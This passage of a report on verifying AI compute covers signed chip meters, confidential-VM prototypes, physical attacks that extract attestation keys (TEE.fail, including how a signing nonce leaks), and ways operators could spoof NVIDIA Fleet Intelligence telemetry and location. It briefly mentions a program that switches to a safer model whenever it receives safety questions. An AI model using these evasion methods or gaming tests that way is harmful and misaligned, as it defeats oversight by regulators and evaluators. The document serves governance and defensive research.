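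The verifier adds up the rows to calculate how much computation could have influenced the model. An operator might try to restart the count by saving a half-trained model and loading it later as ordinary data. The guarantee processor could therefore reject large amounts of outside data unless an auditor had inspected the data or it was several months old. Petrie and Aarne calculate that, with a limit of 10²⁶ operations per job and a three-month delay, it would take at least 30 months to reach 10²⁷ by restarting. But each chip's row comes from performance counters, power readings or an analysis of its instructions, so the row is no more reliable than those sources.

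### Choosing where to sign

| Place of signing | What the verifier must trust | What somebody must build | What exists now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host software | The operator and all the software on the host | Only a signing program | Counters, monitoring programs and signing software |
| CVM | The makers of the processor and GPU, the software in the CVM, and the absence of physical attacks | Approved software and a way to measure work without the disabled counters | CVMs with attested GPUs, and research prototypes |
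| AI chip | The chip's designer and manufacturer | A meter users can't reset, protected storage, a clock, and firmware that signs the readings | Device keys and signed reports on firmware and settings |
| Guarantee processor | Its design and manufacture, the enclosure, and its view of the accelerator | The processor, the enclosure and software to interpret workloads | Designs, and parts such as programmable network cards |

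A CVM is the quickest option that offers any protection against the operator. Petrie and Aarne think it may be secure enough for domestic regulation, because a company would struggle to hide a major effort to break it, but not secure enough to withstand a sophisticated state with unrestricted access to the machines. In 2025, the companies Mithril Security and EQTY Lab were developing signed training records of this kind.

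New firmware could add some of the missing functions to existing chips, but NVIDIA would have to sign it. New circuits would take much longer. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with built-in guarantee hardware would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from the start of development to replace older ones in advanced AI work. If the old chips were recalled, replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*.

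If a guarantee processor fits existing servers without much trouble, deployment might take two to four years. That estimate assumes a $10 million to $100 million research programme and cooperation from data centre operators. For a treaty, the extra work is probably worthwhile, since a rival state is unlikely to accept a record that depends entirely on NVIDIA's secret firmware.

### Prototypes in confidential virtual machines

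In *PAL\*M*, Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) built a system that signs records of how a language model was trained, tested or used. It runs in a CVM on an Intel processor with one H100. The software in the CVM hashes the inputs to a job, runs the job and hashes the outputs. It then passes these hashes, the name of the operation and the verifier's nonce to the processor's security system, which signs them along with a hash of the CVM's software. The evidence also includes the GPU's attestation.

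For a training job, the record covers the settings, the model's architecture, the dataset, the finished model and the tokenizer, which converts text into numbers. The verifier compares their hashes with ones it already trusts, such as the hash of an approved dataset. If chip X spent the hour training, the record could show which data and settings produced the model, but it would not contain N.

Large datasets caused a difficulty. They don't fit in the CVM's memory, so they stay on a disk that the operator controls, and the operator could alter an item after the software had hashed it. The system therefore hashes each item at the moment of use. Training reads the items in random order, though, and a hash chain would give a different result for every order. Chantasantitam and colleagues multiply the hashes instead:

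H(item₁, 1) × H(item₂, 2) × … × H(itemₙ, n) mod q

Here q is a 2,048-bit prime. Multiplication gives the same answer in any order, but each hash includes the item's position in the dataset, so the operator can't swap two items unnoticed.

These were some of the running times, all with the dataset on disk where there was one:

| Job | CVM alone | CVM with signed record | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
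| Training GPT-2 | 401 minutes | 425 minutes | 6% |
| Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B | 258 minutes | 262 minutes | 1.4% |
| Preparing a dataset | 236 seconds | 379 seconds | 60% |
| Answering 50 prompts with Llama | 227 seconds | 256 seconds | 13% |
| Answering one prompt with Llama | 14.5 seconds | 43.3 seconds | 199% |

Hashing the Llama model takes about 27 seconds regardless of how many prompts follow, so it is practical to sign a whole conversation at once but not each answer separately. When the training dataset fit in memory, producing the record added negligible overhead.

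Chantasantitam and colleagues also used Tamarin to prove that an operator controlling the host and the network can't forge or replay the records. The proof assumes the processor and GPU work as designed, and it excludes physical attacks and side channels. The tests were small. GPT-2 has 124 million parameters, and every job ran on a single GPU. Training a leading model involves thousands of GPUs, and the paper leaves records of distributed jobs to future work.

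Shiina and colleagues built a system that records what leaves a CVM. Before an AI agent sends a user's data to an outside service, its software must log the exact contents, the recipient and the reason in a ledger that runs in separate CVMs. It sends the data only after the ledger confirms the entry. The ledger numbers each user's entries and signs the latest number together with the user's nonce, so the user can tell if any entries are missing.

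In the test on 723 tasks, all 13,402 requests that reached the outside services matched entries in the ledger. Each entry took about 43 milliseconds, and the ledger could accept about 880 a second. Two ledgers of that speed could just keep up with 100,000 chips that each make one record a minute. The same rule could apply to computation if the software in the CVM had to log each job before sending it to the GPU.

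### The cost of confidential mode

The CVM itself would also slow operators' workloads. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, by two researchers at Confidential.ai, compares a server with eight B200 GPUs with confidential mode on and off. With well-configured software, confidential mode slowed a large language model's output by about 1.5% on four GPUs and 3% on all eight. With unmodified software, it slowed a smaller model on one GPU by 34% to 39%.

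Calculations on the GPU ran at almost full speed. The delay came from communication, because every command to the GPU crosses an encrypted channel and takes at least 12 microseconds longer. In one test, the processor sent about 181 commands for each step of a model's work, and each step took 2.4 times as long in confidential mode. When the researchers bundled the commands, each step took only 4% longer.

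Training on eight GPUs was 10% to 13% slower, and all of the slowdown came from encrypting the traffic between them. At that rate, a training run that normally takes 100 days would take roughly 10 to 15 days longer. The researchers did not measure traffic between servers, so the slowdown for a large cluster could be different.

A logging program inside a CVM can't use the performance counters, and it can't rely on one of NVIDIA's standard timing functions, which can return negative durations in confidential mode. The program would probably have to estimate N from the commands it sends to the GPU.

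### Genuine signatures on false readings

A signature can't correct a false measurement, and a record signed with chip X's key could be false in three main ways.

The meter could undercount a chip's work if the record gives GPU-hours and the verifier multiplies them by the chip's official top speed. An operator could run the chip faster than that speed, or a manufacturer that colluded with the operator could publish a false one. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests comparing new chips with known ones and measuring the clock speed from a chip's electromagnetic emissions. A guarantee processor could also recalculate a small part of the chip's results. Petrie and Aarne would like the guarantee processor to match one of the 192 main processing units on a Blackwell chip for this purpose. Recalculation would show whether the chip had performed the operations in its log, but not whether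 it had also performed others.

The label could be wrong even if every chip's N is correct. Petrie and Aarne describe a developer who claims to use 80% of a data centre for inference and 20% for training, but uses all of it for one training run. With 100,000 chips at the A100's pace, that run would reach 10²⁵ operations in less than five days, while the records would show only 2 × 10²⁴ operations of training.

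Software could look for typical signs of training, such as steady high utilisation and regular exchanges between chips, but an operator who knew the test could adjust the workload to avoid detection. Keeping the logs makes this riskier, because the verifier can run an improved test on old records years later and the operator can't know what it will find. The tables of operations that the guarantee processors pass between chips would help more, because they show which chips contributed to a model, whatever the operator calls the job.

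Finally, an operator could disguise what a program does. A "training" program might copy finished weights out of the training data instead of learning anything, and the hashes of the program, the data and the model would all still be correct. Another program might pass safety tests by switching to a safer model whenever it receives a question about safety. A verifier could accept only approved training programs, but developers would then need approval for every new method.

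Shiina and colleagues acknowledge that their ledger has a similar weakness, because a company could log encrypted text that only it can read. They assume it won't, because the suspicious entry would stay on record. That assumption may be reasonable for a company that depends on its customers' trust, but a regulator can't make it about an operator under suspicion.

### Recomputing random samples

The main defense against disguised work is to repeat some of it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes a version in which the developer saves the model's weights at regular intervals during training and declares the code and data used in each interval. The verifier picks some intervals at random, starts from the weights saved at the beginning of each, runs the declared code on the declared data and checks that the result is close to the next set of saved weights.

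Suppose a run of 10²⁵ operations has 10,000 intervals and the operator has falsified 1% of them. If the verifier repeats 300, the chance of picking at least one false interval is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

This takes 3% of the original computation, or 3 × 10²³ operations. A thousand chips as fast as the A100 could do it in about two weeks. The verifier would need access to the developer's weights, data and code, so the work would have to run in a CVM or on a separate cluster that both sides guard.

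Sampling is much weaker against an operator who joins parts of two different training runs and presents them as one. Only the interval containing the join is false, and a random sample of 300 intervals out of 10,000 has a 3% chance of including it. The verifier therefore also needs tests that take little enough computation to run on every interval. It could look for a sudden jump in the weights, or check whether the model has memorized the data it was supposedly just trained on.

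Even if an interval can be repeated exactly, the declared history may be false. An operator might choose the starting weights or arrange the data so that a made-up run leads to the model it already has. Requiring random starting weights and a random data order, both of which the verifier can check, would make this much harder. Limited experiments give these defences some support. A random order can't be fixed in advance when a model generates its own training data as it learns, as in some reinforcement learning. A program that copies finished weights out of its data would also give the same result when the verifier reran it, so somebody still has to examine the code.

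Signed meters would make false histories harder to produce. Inventing a convincing training run takes a lot of computation, and if the verifier can account for nearly all of the operator's chip-hours, the operator may not have enough left to do it.

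## Laboratory attacks on signing keys and attestation

All these proposals assume that the operator can't obtain the signing key. In autumn 2025, two research teams published three attacks that used cheap equipment fitted between a server's processor and its memory. At least two recovered keys that Intel processors use for attestation. None recovered a key from an NVIDIA GPU, but one team passed NVIDIA's attestation without one.

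### TEE.fail

Intel's SGX protects a single program inside an area of memory called an enclave. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP each protect a whole virtual machine, which is then called a confidential virtual machine (CVM). The industry calls all three technologies trusted execution environments (TEEs). *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, describes an attack named after this term.

The attacker needs to open the server and have administrator rights on the host. They put an interposer, a small circuit board, between a memory module and its slot, and connect it to a logic analyser, an instrument that records digital signals. Earlier work had put the cost of such a set-up at around $170,000. Chuang and colleagues built theirs for under $1,000 from second-hand parts, using tweezers and simple soldering irons. Their set-up could record only one of the server's many memory channels, so they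 altered the host's operating system to place the data they wanted on that channel.

Researchers tested the attack on recent Intel and AMD server processors with DDR5, the current generation of server memory. Key extraction takes about 15 minutes, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a review by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual.

### Why encrypted memory leaks

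The processor encrypts everything it writes to protected memory, and the attack doesn't break the encryption. It exploits the fact that the encryption is deterministic:

ciphertext = E(key, address, data)

If the processor writes the same data to the same address twice, the same ciphertext appears on the wires both times. An attacker can therefore recognise a repeated value without being able to read it.

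That is enough to recover a signing key. To make an elliptic-curve signature, software picks a secret random number k and multiplies a fixed point on the curve by it. To save time, it first fills a table with small multiples of the point, then uses one table entry for each group of bits in k. The attacker records the ciphertext of every entry as the table fills up, then sees which entries the software uses, and each use reveals a few bits of k.

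The signature itself consists of two numbers, r and s, where

s = (z + r·d) / k mod n.

Here z is the hash of the message, n is a public constant and d is the private key. Once the attacker knows k, d is the only unknown:

d = (s·k − z) / r mod n

Chuang and colleagues needed to watch only one signature.

Intel's earlier version of SGX for personal computers resisted this kind of attack because its encryption also used a value that changed with every write. But it could protect only 512 megabytes, and Intel wanted to protect up to a terabyte on servers. Intel has indicated that it can't change the encryption on existing processors with an update, so they will stay vulnerable. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) concludes that waiting for better hardware isn't realistic for now.

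### The keys the attack recovered

The most valuable key on Intel machines is the Provisioning Certification Key, which certifies the keys that sign attestation reports. Each machine has its own, and Intel issues a certificate for it. Intel's software handles the key inside an enclave, so it passes through main memory. Chuang and colleagues recovered it from there on a machine with the status "UpToDate", the highest level of trust that Intel's verification gives.

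With this key, they could certify their own attestation keys and sign reports about SGX enclaves or TDX machines that didn't exist. One forged report contained nonsensical firmware hashes but still passed verification with the status UpToDate.

The result on AMD was narrower. AMD's newest processors hide a CVM's ciphertext from the host's software, but not from someone watching the memory wires. Chuang and colleagues recovered signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, running inside a CVM. These keys don't sign AMD's attestation reports, but a logging program in a CVM would sign its records with the same kind of key, so an operator could use the attack to forge the records without tampering with the attestation.

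### A genuine GPU report from another computer

Chuang and colleagues ran GPU work without protection while passing attestation for NVIDIA's confidential mode. They forged the CVM's side of the evidence with the stolen Intel key and presented a genuine NVIDIA report from a GPU in a different computer as their own. They did this with two applications, a tool for hosting programming notebooks and a chat interface for a language model. Both used dstack, a software kit for running programs in TDX.

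The weak point is the connection between the two reports. A GPU's report shows that a genuine GPU signed it, but a remote customer relies on the CVM to confirm that this GPU is doing the work. If the CVM doesn't exist, the customer has no such confirmation. A fresh nonce doesn't help, because the attacker can relay it to a genuine GPU in another computer.

How much these attacks undermine the record that chip X performed N operations between 14:00 and 15:00 depends on where the record is signed. PAL\*M, the system by Chantasantitam and colleagues that signs training records, runs in a TDX machine with an H100. An operator with the Intel key could produce a valid record of a training job that never ran, or leave out one that did. This doesn't contradict the system's security proof, which explicitly excludes physical attacks. TEE.fail would not compromise a record signed by the GPU's own key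 if the GPU's firmware had also measured N.

### WireTap and Battering RAM

TEE.fail builds on WireTap, an attack by researchers from the same universities that targeted DDR4, the previous generation of memory. Intel published a single response to both WireTap and Battering RAM, an attack developed by researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham.

Battering RAM's interposer makes two memory addresses lead to the same physical location, so an attacker can change protected data as well as read it through an address they control. The same team at Leuven published a similar attack, BadRAM, in 2024, and Intel and AMD responded with software fixes. The new interposer gets around checks that look for duplicate addresses only at start-up, and KU Leuven says it costs less than 50 euros.

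| Attack | Target | Access | Result | Vendor response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Intel SGX with DDR4 | Interposer that reads memory traffic, under $1,000, less than 45 minutes | Attestation signing key, used to forge reports | Intel: out of scope, no entry in the public catalogue of flaws |
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX with DDR4 | Interposer that redirects addresses, under €50 | Reading and writing of protected memory | Intel: out of scope, but an integrity mode on newer processors can help |
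| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | Interposer that reads memory traffic, under $1,000, about 15 minutes | Intel certification key, and signing keys from inside an AMD CVM | Intel and AMD: out of scope, and AMD plans no mitigation |

Intel recommends the integrity mode, available on its fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors, against attacks that redirect addresses. The mode shouldn't be expected to stop an attacker who only observes memory traffic, and Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists both processor lines as affected by the later attack.

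### Keys that stay inside a chip

These attacks succeeded because sensitive calculations used memory outside the processor. The keys that sign AMD's and NVIDIA's attestation reports stay inside the chip, and an H100's memory sits in the same package as the GPU, with no slot for an interposer. An owner with a laboratory would have to attack the chip itself to get such a key.

One method is fault injection, in which the attacker disturbs the chip at a critical moment to cause an error. Petrie and Aarne describe the most common version, in which a brief change in voltage while the boot code checks a firmware signature can make a false signature pass on a chip without protection against it. DICE would expose the altered firmware by giving it a different signing key, but NVIDIA's Device Identity Key doesn't change with the firmware.

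A better-equipped attacker could look for the key directly. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, cite work that used focused ion beams, which can cut and rewire circuits, and laser scanning microscopes on other chips. They think these tools might be able to extract a GPU's keys but don't demonstrate it.

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that ran custom code on the security processor inside AMD's EPYC Milan chips and read out the secret seed behind the chip's attestation key. Stealing the seed is worse than stealing a single signing key because AMD's attestation keys change with the firmware version. An update should lock out someone who has only the old key, but someone with the seed can calculate the new key too and make the chip appear fully updated when it isn't.

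An attacker can sometimes forge attestation reports without a key. Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026) did this in *FABRICKED* by redirecting traffic inside an AMD system so that its security processor set up the protection wrongly.

A key inside a chip is therefore much safer from an owner with $1,000 and a soldering iron, but researchers have extracted one from a widely used server processor. None of these papers reports extracting a key from an NVIDIA GPU. That is only weak evidence that the GPU can resist such attacks, because few people have had much reason to try them. Regulators don't yet rely on GPU signatures for anything an operator would spend heavily to falsify.

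### "Out of scope"

Intel and AMD don't dispute the results. Intel replied that its memory encryption was never meant to stop an attacker with this kind of access, and pointed to a 2021 paper where it had said so. AMD gave the same answer for SEV-SNP in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). Months before TEE.fail, Rezabek, Passerat-Palmbach and colleagues had warned in *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) that both companies' threat models excluded sophisticated physical attacks, though many users needed protection from them. NVIDIA's threat model, described earlier, has a similar exclusion.

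Customers could easily have missed this exclusion. Wombatech's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025) collects public statements that omitted or contradicted it. For instance, Meta paraphrased an industry group as promising protection against anyone "with physical access to the hardware", and Anthropic wrote that the technology included protections against physical attacks.

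The exclusion is reasonable for a company that rents machines from a large cloud provider. Guards, cameras and layers of access control protect the servers, and an attack with an interposer would require several people to keep quiet. The provider would also risk its whole business to steal from one customer.

Some blockchain networks, by contrast, let anybody join who could show a valid attestation, so the operator of each machine was a stranger who might profit from cheating. WireTap used a forged report to join a test version of one such network, Secret Network. According to the Ritual engineer's review, every network that responded publicly to the attacks either already had controls beyond attestation on who could join or added them afterwards.

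The same problem is more serious for a regulator who suspects the operator. The operator owns the building, employs the guards and can take a server out of service for an afternoon without explaining it to anyone. Concern for its reputation won't deter it much if nobody can detect the attack. Under a treaty, the inspected state could order its cloud companies to cooperate in an attack. The physical attacks that Intel and AMD exclude from their threat models are therefore the regulator's main concern.

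Intel advises anyone relying on attestation to understand how the machines they trust are physically protected. A report from a CVM therefore gives a regulator little more assurance than the operator's own word, unless someone other than the operator controls physical access to the server.

### How far one stolen key reaches

The harm from one stolen key depends mostly on which processors the verifier accepts. Each Intel machine has its own certification key, but a stolen key can be used to sign reports on a different machine. If a verifier accepts any processor that Intel has certified, an operator can open one server, take its key and use it to forge reports for every server it owns.

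A verifier can limit the use of a stolen key by keeping a list of the processor identifier it expects from each server. Intel's certificate for each key contains an identifier unique to that processor, which a thief can't change without Intel's signing key. A key stolen from server 1 therefore can't be used to forge reports from server 2, so the operator has to open every server whose reports it wants to forge.

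That is less of an obstacle than it sounds. A data centre with 100,000 GPUs, eight to a server, has 12,500 servers. At 15 minutes each, the attack would take

12,500 × 0.25 hours ≈ 3,100 hours,

or about eight weeks for ten technicians working 40 hours a week. This is optimistic, since it leaves out the time to shut down and reopen each server, and the researchers had practised on their own equipment. But the argument that physical attacks are too slow to repeat thousands of times applies to editing a chip's circuits. It is much less convincing for an attack that takes 15 minutes. The operator might also need to open only a few hundred servers, if that was all the capacity it wanted to hide.

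An attack on one machine does the most damage when many machines share a secret. Secret Network gave all its validating machines the same master key. Chuang and colleagues extracted one machine's private key directly from its enclave, without using the stolen Intel key, and used it to obtain the master key, which exposed the whole network's confidential data. Any logging scheme in which many chips share a MAC key would have the same weakness.

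Revocation can limit the damage once somebody knows about the theft. A factory reset on Intel's machines also gives them a new identity, and endorsements of the old one stop working. But a copied key still works normally for its owner, and the verifier may never learn of the theft.

### Binding the processor to the GPU

Since TEE.fail combined evidence from two computers, an obvious remedy is to check the evidence together. Intel's attestation service can now verify a CVM and its NVIDIA GPUs in a single procedure. A draft at the IETF, the body that sets internet standards, defines a format for the combined result on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Before releasing any secrets, a customer can use this result to confirm that the processor, virtual machine and GPUs are cryptographically bound.

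This prevents an honest CVM from accepting a report from the wrong GPU. Whether it also works against an operator who has the Intel key depends on what creates the connection between the CVM and the GPU. If the CVM's software creates it by putting the GPU's identity into the CVM's own signed report, the operator can forge that whole report and match it to a genuine one from the GPU.

The verifier could instead keep a list of which processor and GPUs belong to each server. That would expose a report borrowed from an unlisted GPU in another building, but it wouldn't stop an operator who stole the key from a listed server. This operator could let the server's own GPUs answer every challenge correctly while sending the customer's work to unprotected machines. To rule that out, the GPU would have to sign a statement about the work it had done, so the verifier would again need signed meters inside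 the chip.

### Proof that a machine is in a known data centre

Customers worried about physical attacks would want to know who has physical control of the machine, but ordinary attestation doesn't show this. The Ritual engineer points out that anyone can download the firmware Google publishes for its CVMs and run it on suitable hardware in a basement. The resulting report would look exactly like one from Google's cloud. Azure, by contrast, supplies a certificate showing that the machine runs in its cloud.

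Several schemes fill this gap. AMD can issue cloud companies a special key for signing reports, whose certificate names the company. Intel has designed Platform Ownership Endorsements, in which the owner signs a statement about each machine's identifier, and now ships them with its attestation software, according to Sakurai. Sakurai's own proposal, TEE Anchor, does much the same for Intel, AMD and Arm processors with ordinary certificates:

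1. The organisation that manages a server reads the processor's unique identifier from evidence that the manufacturer has signed.
2. It issues its own certificate for that identifier.
3. The verifier checks the attestation report as usual, then compares the identifier in the report with the one in the organisation's certificate.

The attacker's own server fails the last step because nobody has issued a certificate for it. A stolen key doesn't help, since the manufacturer's certificate ties the key to the processor it came from. The extra check takes about five milliseconds. The prototype ran on Intel hardware, but the Arm version ran in an emulator because no production chips were available.

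*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) also uses a second piece of hardware. Many servers contain a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component that records hashes of the software as the machine starts and can sign them. The cloud company certifies the TPM, and the verifier checks that the TPM's records match those in the CVM's report. This check is meant to catch an operator who mixes evidence from different machines, and the paper proves that it does so even if the host's software is malicious. The design is slower, because the TPM takes around 300 to 550 milliseconds to sign, and any flaw in the TPM gives attackers a new way to defeat the check.

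All of these schemes trust the organisation that runs the data centre. Rezabek and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that a provider caught attacking its own servers would lose far more than it gained. TEE Anchor's threat model excludes attackers with physical access to the organisation's machines. The schemes therefore help a customer whose service provider rents from a reputable cloud, and they help an export regulator notice that a chip has left that cloud. They don't help a regulator who suspects the cloud itself, because the cloud would be certifying its own conduct.

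TEE Anchor lets any organisation issue the certificate, not just the operator. An inspector could visit, record each processor's identifier and sign the certificates. The inspector would then need some way of knowing that nobody had opened the servers after the visit.

### Recognising a GPU by its physical fingerprint

Another approach does not rely on a secret key. Manufacturing leaves small differences between any two chips, and these affect the timing of their operations. A verifier could measure these differences before a chip is sold and check them again later. An operator who had extracted the chip's key would still need the chip itself to pass this check.

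Tee and Happel's method makes the GPU's processing units race repeatedly to increase a shared counter. The order in which they reach it varies from chip to chip, so it can serve as a fingerprint. An attacker could easily record and replay a single fixed fingerprint, so the race also depends on a seed, a random number that the verifier sends. The verifier must record the chip's response to each seed in advance and never reuse a seed.

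The test ran ten times per seed, with two seeds, on each of 24 rented H200 GPUs, for 480 runs in all. The program identified the correct GPU from a single run 98.8% of the time. When it used the better match from two runs, its accuracy was 100% (95% confidence interval 98.5% to 100%).

Those are good results for a first attempt, but large fleets need lower error rates. If a verifier tested 100,000 chips once a day and 98.8% of the identifications were right, it would have 1,200 errors to investigate every day. The confidence interval for paired runs still allows up to 1,500 errors a day. Picking a chip out of 24 is also easier than picking one out of 100,000, although a verifier that knows which chip should be responding only needs to compare the response with that chip's earlier results. Nobody has yet shown that the fingerprints stay the same after years of use, a move to another building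 or a change in temperature.

The program's run time is also a problem if the verifier wants to estimate the chip's distance from the reply. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, so an operator who made the program 1% faster would gain 29 milliseconds, enough for a signal in optical fibre to travel to a place 2,900 kilometres away and back. The method also fails if somebody can simulate a particular chip quickly enough, and Tee and Happel say that nobody could rule this out until people had repeatedly tried to break the method.

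Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, measured the delay between each of a GPU's processing units and different parts of its memory. The delays hardly changed on one GPU kept under full load for six hours. Their program also told two GPUs apart with 100% accuracy, but these were different products with different numbers of processing units, so the test doesn't show that the method can distinguish two chips of the same model. Alpay and Alpay rely on earlier work by others for evidence of that.

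The measurements revealed the type of chip. A B200 consists of two pieces of silicon, and memory on the far piece took about 30 clock cycles longer to reach. A provider that charged for a B200 but supplied an older chip would have trouble imitating that delay. But because the map of these delays never changes, a dishonest provider might record it once and send the copy whenever anyone asks. Alpay and Alpay describe their method as useful with cooperative hosts but not tamper-proof against a host with physical control.

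Like an attestation report, a fingerprint identifies only the chip, so an operator could still attach a genuine one to a false N.

### Sealed enclosures

If the operator is the suspect, most of these defences depend on preventing it from physically accessing the hardware, or at least detecting when it has done so. Petrie and Aarne distinguish tamper-evident enclosures, which show marks when somebody has opened them, from tamper-responsive ones, which detect the intrusion and permanently disable the accelerator before the attacker can reach the keys.

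They think tamper evidence is enough for checking what an operator has done, because it deters anyone who wants to avoid discovery. Inspectors wouldn't have to look at every server. As with recomputed training intervals, 300 random checks would have a 95% chance of exposing an operator that had opened 1% of its servers, if the seals always showed that a server had been opened.

Hardware that has to enforce a rule in future, such as a limit on the size of training runs, needs tamper response, because a tamper-evident seal won't deter an operator that has decided to break the rule openly.

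TEE.fail also affects what the enclosure must contain. Petrie and Aarne's design encloses the accelerator and the guarantee processor, a separate chip that measures and signs. That may be sufficient if those two produce the record. If a CVM signs it, the enclosure must also contain the host's processor and all its memory modules, because the attacker installs the interposer between them.

This makes maintenance awkward. If a memory module failed, either an inspector would have to attend the repair or the operator would have to leave the broken module in place. The enclosure also has to let out the heat of some of the hottest chips in commercial use, and a tamper-responsive enclosure triggered by mistake would destroy an expensive accelerator. Petrie and Aarne's rough guess is that developers would tolerate a cost increase of 1% to 2% in ordinary circumstances, about 5% if regulations required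 it, and perhaps 20% with high-level support.

An inspector could seal each server, sign a certificate for its processor and GPUs, and revoke the certificate if the seal was found broken. To forge a report, the operator would then have to open the enclosure without leaving a mark. Nobody has published a test of whether that is possible with a sealed AI server.

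## Systems in use: signed reports from Nvidia's data centre GPUs

Signed records of a chip's work exist only as designs and prototypes, but NVIDIA already collects signed attestation reports from GPUs in commercial data centres. It does this through Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring service that it plans to make compulsory for some overseas cloud companies. The GPU does not sign most of the data that the service collects, including all of the location data.

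### How Fleet Intelligence works

The operator installs a program called the agent on each server. According to NVIDIA's *Architecture*, the agent takes GPU readings from the monitoring program DCGM and adds information about the host's processor, memory, disks and network. It sends all of this to a cloud service that NVIDIA runs, where the operator can view its machines on a dashboard.

By default, the agent sends telemetry once a minute and runs an attestation once every 24 hours, according to NVIDIA's *Configuration*. The operator can also request an attestation at any time. The agent gets a nonce from NVIDIA's servers and then collects signed measurements from the GPU. NVIDIA's attestation service checks the measurements and reports a pass or fail to Fleet Intelligence.

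NVIDIA supports this daily attestation check only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs. Fleet Intelligence also accepts telemetry from Hopper GPUs such as the H100, but the H100 sends it unsigned, even though the chip can sign attestation reports for customers who use confidential mode. NVIDIA's *RPM Installation* states that the attestation applies only to systems outside confidential mode. Fleet Intelligence therefore doesn't check a Blackwell GPU running with a confidential virtual machine (CVM), though the customer can.

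The lack of signed reports from Hopper GPUs matters for export control because smuggled chips include older models. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that the research group C4ADS examined trade between 2022 and 2025 and identified $13.4 million worth of A100, H100 and AD102-series GPUs passing through Southeast Asian routes. None of these GPUs can give Fleet Intelligence a signed report.

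The operator also controls the agent, and can edit a settings file on the host to turn off attestation, change how often it happens, or exclude readings such as power. The operator can also remove the machine from the service with one command. These options are sensible for a customer who has chosen to monitor its own equipment, but a regulator would need NVIDIA to notice when an operator uses them and to ask why.

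### What the GPU signs and what the host adds

In the press report *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, Jacobs wrote that the service's data could pinpoint where each GPU was physically operating. In its own description of the service, however, NVIDIA mentions device signatures only for the measurements used in the integrity check.

The agent's published source code supports the narrower reading. NVIDIA's documentation for the attestation code, pkg.go.dev's *attestation* (2026), lists the fields in each GPU's attestation record as the evidence, the certificate, the nonce, the chip type and several version numbers. The evidence contains the GPU's signature. A different part of the agent assembles the telemetry, taking the machine's identifier, the time and the readings from software on the host.

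| Item | Where it comes from | Does the GPU sign it? |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes of firmware and settings | GPU | Yes |
| Nonce | NVIDIA's server, returned by the GPU | Yes |
| Driver and firmware versions | GPU's evidence, with copies beside it | Yes, except the copies |
| GPU's public key | Certificate | The certificate chain leads back to NVIDIA |
| Utilisation, power, temperature and errors | GPU, by way of the driver and DCGM | No |
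| Serial number, as text | Host | No |
| Machine identifier and time of reading | Host | No |
| Network address and hosting company | Host, with a lookup based on the address | No |
| Site where the machine is | Operator | No |

Suppose an operator runs chip X at full speed between 14:00 and 15:00 but wants it to look idle. The agent's licence lets anyone modify the code, so the operator could run a version that sends sixty low readings in that hour. NVIDIA would receive the readings with a valid login token, which the agent gets when the operator enrols the machine. The token identifies the account that the data came from, but doesn't show whether the agent has been modified. The next attestation would also pass, because the GPU's firmware hasn't changed.

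Publishing the code lets customers check what the agent sends about them, but it doesn't help NVIDIA find out which version a customer is running.

The location data are no stronger. NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)* lets the user assign each machine to a "compute zone", a group of machines in the same data centre, state or country. The agent also looks up the hosting company from the machine's public network address, as pkg.go.dev's *machineinfo* (2026) shows. But an operator can move a server to another country and keep the same public address by sending its traffic through the old site. The agent has a standard setting for sending its traffic through another computer, because many companies' firewalls require it. The GPU's signed report would still pass, since the chip and firmware would be the same.

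Users can download the inventory report as a plain table, which anyone can edit, so a regulator should get the results directly from NVIDIA. Customers can also choose how long the service keeps their data (the default is 365 days), so data for the relevant month may be deleted before an auditor requests it.

### From an optional tool to a requirement

NVIDIA announced the service in December 2025 as optional software that customers would install themselves. Jacobs pointed out that this made it a poor defence against smuggling, since an operator with something to hide could decline to install it. NVIDIA made the service generally available in May 2026, after trials with customers including the cloud companies Lambda and IREN.

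In November 2026, Tom's Hardware reported, citing Bloomberg, that NVIDIA had begun to require cloud companies in Southeast Asia to enrol in the service to become official partners, a status that brings preferred access to chips. The service was still voluntary elsewhere, and NVIDIA didn't automatically receive location data from every customer who used it.

The announcement of 30 November went further, covering some specialist AI cloud companies, often called neoclouds, anywhere outside the United States. According to CBS News, NVIDIA will visit customers' sites after delivery to check that the chips are still there. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) noted that NVIDIA gave neither a starting date nor a method for verifying location, and TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities*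 found no details of penalties for companies that refuse.

NVIDIA's figure of more than 100,000 GPUs covered combines GPUs that sign reports with Hopper GPUs that only send telemetry. It includes only GPUs whose owners have enrolled them, and a smuggler wouldn't enrol. The service can therefore reveal smuggling only when a chip is missing from it, so someone has to compare the enrolled chips with a list of those that NVIDIA and its resellers have sold to each company. That comparison is difficult because many chips pass through server makers, distributors and small resellers before they reach a data centre.

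### Locating a chip by the delay of its reply

Measuring how long a signature takes to arrive could reveal much more about a chip's location than the signature alone. In December 2025, an NVIDIA official said that the new software would estimate a chip's location from communication delays with NVIDIA's servers, according to TRT World. The settings NVIDIA has since published for the agent don't include such a measurement. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) described the feature in September as still in development, though a rudimentary version had already worked on H100s.

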